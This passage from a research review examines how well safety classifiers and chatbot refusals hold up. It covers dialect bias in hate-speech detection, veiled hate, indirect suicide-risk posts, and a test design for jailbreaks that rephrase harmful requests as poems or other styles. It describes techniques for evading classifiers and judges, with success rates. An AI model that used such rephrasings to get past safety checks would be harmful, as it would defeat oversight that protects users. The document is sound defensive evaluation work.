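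Two features of the design probably exaggerate the weakness. The program that wrote the arguments rejected candidates that failed a safety filter, so the benchmark favours texts that had already passed one automated check. Su and colleagues also call the texts "policy-compliant", meaning they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats, so a classifier that follows a policy against such violations should let many of them through. Whether a platform should remove a hostile argument about immigration is partly a political question.

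The detection rates also cover only hateful posts. Qwen3Guard flagged more posts when they referred to the target group in coded language than when they named it. This might mean that it recognized the coded references, or that it flags any vague language. Testing it on harmless posts in the same style would distinguish the two explanations.

Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't reconstruct the missing step in the argument. When the researchers supplied that step, Qwen3 4B's detection of the veiled posts rose from 23% to 92%. But the step states outright what the post only implied, for example that the group harms the community, so the increase may show only that the model recognises open hostility, which it already did in 94% of the original posts.

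### Dialect and false alarms

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied whether classifiers mistake it for abuse. They used two large collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, tweets in African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

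Classifiers trained on the tweets learned the same association. One wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the paper calls White-aligned English. For the other, the rates for "abusive" were 26% and 5%. The second classifier also labelled 31% of the hateful, abusive or spam tweets in White-aligned English as ordinary, compared with 4% of those in African American English. Tweets in African American English seem more likely to be labelled harmful, whatever they say.

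These false positive rates may be too low, because they are calculated on the assumption that the crowd workers' labels are correct. If a worker wrongly called a friendly tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the mistake would not count as a false positive. Sap and colleagues therefore also tested the labelling, by giving workers 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, workers said that tweets in African American English could offend someone 43% of the time. This fell to 33% when workers were told about the dialect, and to 30% when they were also asked to consider the author's likely race.

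In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets. This tendency can be at least partly corrected. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signs of the dialect, and reported a substantially lower false positive rate with little loss in detection.

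*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) covers a narrower form of the problem. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

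Part of this disagreement comes from the setup. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while systems such as WildGuard and Llama Guard saw only the post. WildGuard is also built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than tweets. Still, a platform that used these systems on posts alone would have the same problem.

Changing a classifier's instructions helped in some cases. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 45 to 64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change separated the two slightly but also made real abuse more likely to get through. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard couldn't be adjusted this way in the test, because their output didn't vary with the prompt.

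### Indirect signs of suicide risk

People in distress often write indirectly, usually without meaning to evade a classifier. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit ones, such as a metaphor or a remark that the world would be better off without the writer. It defines a "robustness gap" as the difference in recall and F1 between the two groups. This is similar to comparing a poem with a direct request, but the groups contain different posts rather than two versions of the same posts. Some of the gap could therefore exist because the implicit posts are more ambiguous, even to a trained reader.

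Test data for indirect wording can be artificial. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) used a language model to write casual messages that hint at a wish to disappear without mentioning death. This is a practical way to get sensitive examples, but it tests whether a classifier recognises hints written by a language model, and new slang among teenagers could look quite different.

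*Beyond the Flag* (2026) sorts posts into levels of risk: general indicators, suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour and attempts. Suicidal thoughts, including passive ones, were the hardest level for every method. A Gemini model had the best F1, 32, and OpenAI's moderation service scored 15. This level contained 54 posts, 10.5% of the total, so assigning every post to it would have scored 19.

The moderation services scored highest on the attempts level, with an F1 of 71 to 73, but they put too many posts in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68 on attempts and 79 on general indicators, where the services scored 40 to 42. If a counselling service used these levels to decide whom to contact first, overuse of the top level would put less urgent cases ahead of people in immediate danger. F1 for a single level doesn't measure how often that happens, because it counts a mistake of one level the same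 as a mistake of three.

### How scores decide what people read

Triage means using classifier scores to decide which items people review and in what order. Hartmann and colleagues describe several ways to use a score. A system can show it to a human moderator as guidance, send only borderline items to people, or, on a website with few staff, delete everything above a threshold. Jigsaw, the Google company that developed Perspective, discourages full automation because the models make mistakes.

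When reviewers can't read everything, their capacity sets the real cut-off. Suppose they read 2,000 items a day, starting with the highest-scoring. An item gets read today only if fewer than 2,000 items rank above it, whatever the official threshold is. If at least 2,000 new items rank above it every day, nobody ever reads it.

A message's style can therefore delay its review without changing its label. Suppose a direct message about self-harm scores 0.95 and has 300 items ahead of it in the review queue, while an indirect version scores 0.75 and has 2,600 ahead of it. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both, so the label flip rate would show no change. But reviewers read the direct message that day and the indirect one the next day at the earliest.

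A classifier's scores can also help rank posts for review even when its threshold misses many hateful ones. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts at its threshold, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. A reviewer who worked down from the highest scores would find many of the texts that the threshold missed. If the queue also contained explicit abuse, though, most of the implicitly hateful texts would probably rank below the explicit abuse.

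When people review only borderline posts, they don't see the classifier's mistakes outside that range. If the system automatically removes posts that score above 0.9 and people review those between 0.5 and 0.9, a friendly post in dialect that scores 0.7 gets a human check, but one that scores 0.95 is removed without review. A veiled threat that scores 0.4 stays up because no one reviews it.

Human review doesn't automatically correct these errors, either. The crowd workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment judged the same kind of tweets more harshly when they weren't told the dialect. Retraining a classifier on reviewers' decisions could also teach it their bias.

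### A failure that the average hides

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of harmful messages in ordinary wording but only 60% of those in a particular style, such as a dialect or slang. That style appears in 5% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages in that style and 0.1% of other harmless messages.

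| | Ordinary wording | The style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Missed | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| Harmless messages | 989,010 | 9,990 | 999,000 |
| False alarms | about 989 | about 500 | about 1,489 |

Overall recall is 88.5%, 1.5 percentage points below recall for ordinary wording. An operator who watched only that figure would probably not notice that the classifier misses 40% of harmful messages in one style.

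The same style produces about a third of the false alarms, although only 1% of harmless messages use it. In this style, reviewers see about 17 false alarms for each harmful message, compared with slightly more than one in ordinary wording, so they may start to skim messages written this way. Harmless messages from people who write this way are also flagged 50 times as often as everyone else's.

Limited review capacity makes this worse. The classifier flags about 2,374 messages. If reviewers can read only 2,000, they drop the 374 with the lowest scores. In the worst case, these include all 30 harmful messages in this style that the classifier caught. Recall for the style is then zero, while overall recall falls only to 85.5%.

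Lowering the threshold for this style alone would catch more of its harmful messages but also flag more harmless ones. If recall rose from 60% to 90% and the false positive rate rose from 5% to 20%, reviewers would find 15 more harmful messages and get about 1,500 more false alarms. A suicide-prevention service might accept 100 false alarms for each additional harmful message, but a forum looking for insults probably wouldn't.

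## What a robustness test would need to measure

A sound test would put each harmful request in plain prose and in several other styles, and do the same with harmless requests. For every version, it would record whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer and whether the classifier flagged it. None of the main published studies does all of this, although several do parts of it well.

### Matched requests

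If the topic were zoo tigers, the test set would contain a request for help stealing a tiger and a request about sponsoring one, each in plain prose and as a ballad. The table gives invented figures for the share of each kind that each of two classifiers flags.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, ballad | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless, plain | 2% | 2% |
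| Harmless, ballad | 2% | 45% |

If researchers tested only harmful requests, B would look completely robust. The last row shows that B reacts to the ballad form itself. An operator who raised its threshold to stop the false alarms would probably start to miss harmful ballads. Sangfor's guard model behaved much like B on role-play before retraining. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, but tested the harmless ones only in plain form.

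Matching also makes it possible to compare results across phrasings of a single request. *Say It Differently* (2025) put the same prompts in many linguistic styles and reported the share of unsafe answers in each style that appeared only after the restyling. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 7% to 65% when a model rewrote the prompts to fit a natural context.

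That rise is far too large to be chance, but a count of newly unsafe answers can mislead when the effect is small, because chatbots' answers are partly random. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to any version of a request 10% of the time, then 9% of requests will get a harmful answer in verse but not in prose, even if verse makes no difference. Researchers should also count the requests that get a harmful answer only in prose, or send the plain version twice as a control, similar to Demirkiran and Ernstberger's control, which changed only the spacing.

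A robustness test needs to vary topics as well as styles. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) compared direct prompts with several humanities-style rewrites across many chatbots. The four hazard categories where the rewrites succeeded most often, with attack success rates between 60% and 69%, ranged from election-related advice to violent crime. A classifier may handle some of those topics much better than others, but the benchmark tests only chatbots.

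### Checking that the meaning survived

If a poem no longer asks for anything harmful, a classifier is right to let it through. Asking people whether the rewrite is still harmful, as Eiras and colleagues did for restyled answers, is a good start but isn't quite enough for requests, because a precise question about one poison could become a vague one about poisons in general and still count as harmful. A better check is to have one person write down what the rewrite asks for without seeing the original, then have someone else decide whether a full answer to that request would also answer the original.

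Automatic checks take less effort, but their thresholds are hard to set. Requiring at least 98% confidence from the paraphrase filter that Pinneri and Louizos used raised its precision in a standard test from 64% to 92%. But at that threshold it accepted only 24 sentence pairs and rejected 93% of the true paraphrases. A strict filter probably also keeps mostly the mildest rewrites, which are the least likely to get past refusals or classifiers.

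Another option is to send each rewrite to a model without refusal training and discard those that never produce a harmful answer, as Sharma and colleagues did. This removes rewrites that no longer ask for anything harmful, but also any that the model couldn't follow. It works best when people also check the rewrites and the results include the share that failed in each style. That share matters because a style that loses the request in half its rewrites is less useful to an attacker, even if the other half get past the classifier.

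### Holding out whole styles

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful poems, trains a classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200. A good score shows that the classifier recognises more poems of that kind, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would recognise harmful requests written in archaic prose or legal jargon. Training Sangfor's guard model on classical Chinese, for example, barely changed its results on mathematical notation.

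The test should therefore keep some styles out of training entirely. It should also keep out some of the underlying requests, since a classifier might recognise a familiar request in a new style. Crossing the two gives four groups:

| | Request used in training | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Style used in training | Easiest | Tests new content |
| New style | Tests new wording | Closest to a new attack |

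The results can also depend on which program writes the rephrasings. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic patterns, and suggest human-written variants as a stronger test. If the same language model writes all the poems, a classifier could learn that model's style and do well on its poems but fail on a poem by a person.

For most commercial classifiers, outsiders don't know which styles the developer used in training. After a classifier's release, they can still write new prompts in styles that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Young's new prompts were a step in this direction, although they also differed from the public ones in content.

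### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Two classifiers' recall figures are comparable only if both flag about the same share of harmless text. The simplest method is to choose a false positive rate, such as 1% on ordinary harmless prompts, and set each classifier's threshold to match. Researchers would then keep that threshold for every style, because people running a real service don't know in advance whether the next message will be a poem, and report recall and the false positive rate for each style.

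It helps to report recall at several false positive rates because operators can tolerate different rates. A service with few human reviewers, for example, needs a rate low enough for them to keep up with what gets flagged. Measuring low rates takes a lot of harmless text, though. If a classifier flags 3 of 300 harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

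Margins of error also need some care, because ten rewrites of one request aren't ten independent tests. If the classifier misses one poem about stealing a tiger, it will probably miss others. When each request has $m$ rewrites, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one request are (from 0 to 1), the usual margin of error needs to grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of 1,000 rewrites. Treating them all as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If they come from 100 requests with ten rewrites each, and the correlation between rewrites of the same request ($\rho$) is 0.5, the margin is about 5.8 points. With 500 requests and two rewrites each, it would be 3.0 points. Writing more requests is therefore usually better than rewriting the same ones more often. Researchers can estimate the margin without knowing $\rho$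 by repeatedly resampling whole requests, with all their rewrites, and measuring how much the miss rate varies.

### The chatbot and the classifier on the same item

Even with good separate figures for the chatbot and the classifier, the joint evasion rate can remain almost unknown. Suppose 60% of rephrasings get a harmful answer, and an input classifier misses 20% of all the rephrasings. In general, if the two rates are $a$ and $b$,

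$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{joint evasion rate}\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

so here the joint rate can be anything from 0% to 20%. The next table shows three possibilities for 1,000 rephrasings. Each pair of columns is a two-by-two table with the same totals.

| | No overlap: missed | No overlap: flagged | Independent: missed | Independent: flagged | Full overlap: missed | Full overlap: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
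| Harmful answer | 0 | 600 | 120 | 480 | 200 | 400 |
| No harmful answer | 200 | 200 | 80 | 320 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

The share of rephrasings that get past both the chatbot's refusals and the classifier is 0%, 12% or 20%. Transfer depends on the classifier's miss rate among the rephrasings that got past the refusals, which is 0%, 20% or 33% respectively.

The rephrasings that get past the chatbot's refusals and those that get past the classifier could have no overlap if the classifier misses only poems so obscure that the chatbot can't follow them either. They could overlap completely if replacing the harmful words with milder ones defeats both systems.

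Mixing styles can also increase the overlap between the two failures. Suppose half the rephrasings are poems, of which 90% get past the chatbot's refusals and 35% get past the classifier. The other half are legal prose, for which the rates are 30% and 5%. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%. But even if the two failures are independent within each style, 16.5% of rephrasings get past both, not 12%, because poems are more likely than legal prose to get past each one. This is another reason to report each style separately.

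Finding the joint rate requires recording both results for each item. Xin and colleagues published such a breakdown for one chatbot, Mistral-7B. Recording both means sending every prompt to the chatbot, including those the input classifier flags. In a live service, the classifier would block those prompts, so nobody would learn whether the chatbot would have answered them. The output classifier should then read the same answer that the judge grades, because a second attempt may produce a different one.

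To also measure transfer, the test needs the classifier's results on the direct versions of the successful requests and, for the output classifier, on harmful answers in plain prose.

### Carried-over and adaptive attacks

Results for carried-over attacks and adaptive attacks belong in separate tables because they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar distinction between attacks built on the system under test and attacks built on another one. They liken careless comparisons of attack success rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be meaningless even if both figures were accurate.

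*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) describes an adaptive style test. Its researchers ran a program called StyleAttack separately against each classifier, at two strengths. The program rewrites a prompt in different styles and uses the classifier's verdicts to choose among them, so each classifier faced prompts tailored to it. The researchers' own classifier, HyPE, was the most robust, with attack success rates 21 and 55 percentage points below those of the runner-up on two datasets. An attack counted as successful if the classifier changed its label to harmless, so these are miss rates and don't show whether any model would have given the attacker something useful.

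Reports of adaptive attacks should also state how many attempts the attacker had for each request (the budget), whether they saw the classifier's score or only its verdict, and how the test combined the attempts into a success rate. A success rate for single attempts can't be compared with the chance that at least one of 40 works. The clearest solution is to report both, along with success rates at a few budgets in between, and to give attackers the same budget against every classifier. For human attackers, hours are probably a better unit than attempts.

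### The judge is a classifier too

All of these rates depend on the judge, which is itself a classifier that an unusual style may mislead.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. One dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals. The best judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer on each. JADES's published scores imply that it missed 20 of 211 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 189 harmless ones.

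The other dataset, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers and no refusals, so most of the easy cases are gone. JADES did best again. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of the answers, but only 64.7% of those it labeled harmful were harmful. That means it caught 55 of the 73 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 harmless ones. Its verdicts would give a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total. A two-by-two table would still be affected by both kinds, because it depends on each answer being labeled correctly.

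These figures may be optimistic for verse. Both datasets are in English, and the attacks include nested stories and prompts rewritten by the program PAIR, but no poetry. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, although that can't explain why JADES led on the other dataset.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open models and found that, on average, they were only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier labelled about 88% of Mu's first dataset correctly, but in this study its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to direct requests.

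The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers then tested the four judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this pool. This was a test of hard cases, because StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless answer in it, so the results don't show that the judges do no better than chance on chatbot answers in general.

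In the study, all the judges agreed on some requests and were still wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that every other judge got wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but the result suggests that judges share weaknesses, and a majority vote like the one Bisconti and colleagues used doesn't remove them.

### How a biased judge shifts the result

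If the true rate of harmful answers is $\theta$, and the judge has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the rate it reports will on average be

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

This correction is standard in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, with $r$ and $f$ estimated from a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

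The HarmBench classifier's results on the restyled answers from Eiras and colleagues show what can happen when style changes $r$ and $f$. Exactly half of the answers in each column are harmful.

| | Original answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's recall | 88% | 64% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 22% | 14% |
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Rate the judge reports | 55% | 39% |
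| Corrected with the error rates for original answers | 50% | 26% |
| Corrected with the error rates for stories | | 50% |

The judge's scores would show a 16-point drop when nothing had changed. Correcting both figures with the error rates for original answers would increase the apparent drop to 24 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for different models without a good reason, and the same caution should apply to different styles.

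Estimating the error rates for each style takes a lot of labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers give an error range less than 10 points wide, partly because the true rate comes out at zero and the range can't extend below that. The judge in that example wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers and misses 10% of harmful ones. With the same judge and a reported rate of 50%, their formula gives almost 900 labels. With a judge as good as JADES on JailbreakQR, only about 150 would be enough at a true rate of 50%.

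Weaknesses that the judge shares with the output classifier are harder to detect. Suppose 600 of 1,000 rephrasings get harmful answers, and the output classifier misses 120 of those answers, so the true joint evasion rate is 12%. The judge recognises 90% of the harmful answers that the classifier flagged, but only half of those it missed. It therefore counts 492 harmful answers, 60 of them unflagged, which gives a measured joint evasion rate of 6%. This is half the true rate, even though the judge's overall recall is 82%, which might seem acceptable.

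To catch this, people need to label a sample of answers from all four cells of the two-by-two table, including those that the judge called harmless and the classifier didn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of the judge's positives that people confirm, which removes false alarms but can't recover harmful answers that the judge missed. Using a judge from a different model family than the classifier also helps, as does showing the judge the plain request with the answer, so that it doesn't have to interpret the poem.

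False alarms build up when attackers make many attempts. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES wrongly flagged only 3.9% of harmless answers as successful attacks. If a chatbot gave 40 harmless answers to one request and the errors were independent, there would be an 80% chance that JADES flagged at least one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which may try thousands of versions of a prompt, had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

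### What the published studies do

The next table compares eight studies against these requirements. "Not known" means the classifiers' developers haven't said enough about their training data, and a dash means the study had no classifier.

| Study | Harmful items in plain and changed form | Harmless items in the same form | People checked the meaning | New styles or methods | Fixed false positive rate | Chatbot and classifier on the same item | Attack aimed at the classifier |
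|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues | Yes | No | No | – | – | – | – |
| Xin and colleagues | Yes | Plain only | No | Not known | No | One chatbot | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues | No | No | No | Not known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Yes | Yes | Model only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eiras and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | No | No | Yes |
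| Young | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ming and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of the "yes" entries are generous. Pinneri and Louizos used the guard models themselves to determine which answers were harmful in the first place. Their study and the one by Eiras and colleagues both restyled answers, not requests. In their attack, Eiras and colleagues added text directly to answers, without getting a chatbot to write it. Ming and colleagues count as having tested new styles because they scored each version of their guard model on styles it hadn't yet been trained on.

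Some studies tested harmless text in the same styles, and others recorded results for both the chatbot and the classifier, but none did both. They therefore can't show whether a classifier that catches successful rephrasings responds to the harm or just the style. Xin and colleagues would have come closest if they had also rewritten their harmless prompts, which they already had in matched pairs.

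### What the test would cost

Most of the cost of a robustness test is human labour. A test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, each written in plain prose and six other styles, would have 4,200 prompts. At the speeds and prices that Xin and colleagues measured, Llama Guard would check them in about two minutes, while o3 would take around eight hours and cost $40. GradSafe, at 41 seconds per prompt, would need about two days.

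Checking the meaning of 3,600 rewrites would take 120 hours of work if two people each spent a minute on every rewrite. Labelling 200 answers for each of the seven forms would take another 140 hours if two people each spent three minutes on every answer. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used a commercial labelling service for 4,272 more. They left out commercial chatbots, partly because sending harmful queries often got their accounts suspended. A test of a commercial service may therefore need the company's permission.

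Even this test would be too small if few poems got past the chatbot's refusals. If 40% of the 300 harmful poems succeeded, there would be 120 poems for measuring the classifier's miss rate, and a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. If only 5% succeeded, there would be 15 poems, and a classifier that caught all 15 could still have a true miss rate of 18%. Better refusal training therefore makes transfer harder to measure, and tests on the chatbots that refuse most reliably would need thousands of requests or an attack that works more often.

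A smaller first study could use one open chatbot, two styles of rephrasing and a classifier with an adjustable threshold. Running everything on the researchers' own hardware would avoid hidden filters. The study would reveal little about other styles, but it could show whether the rephrasings that get past the chatbot's refusals also get past the classifier.

### Releasing or withholding the prompts

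Other researchers need the prompts to check a result properly. With public prompts, they could also test new classifiers on the same items and look for rewrites that had lost the original meaning. Ming and colleagues released their prompts because researchers had rarely done so in earlier work on new attacks.

The main argument against releasing the prompts is that a poem that gets dangerous instructions from a current chatbot is useful to people who want those instructions. Publication also makes the test less useful, because developers may train on the prompts, deliberately or not, and their style is then no longer held out. Withholding the prompts, as Icaro Lab did with its handwritten poems, reduces both risks.

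Researchers could publish the harmless requests in every style, since these carry little risk and are the part most often missing from existing tests. They could also publish a table listing each harmful prompt's style, topic and results, but not its text. Others could then recalculate the joint evasion rate and its margin of error, although they couldn't check the judge's decisions. Researchers could share the harmful prompts themselves with vetted researchers and hold back a few styles for later tests.
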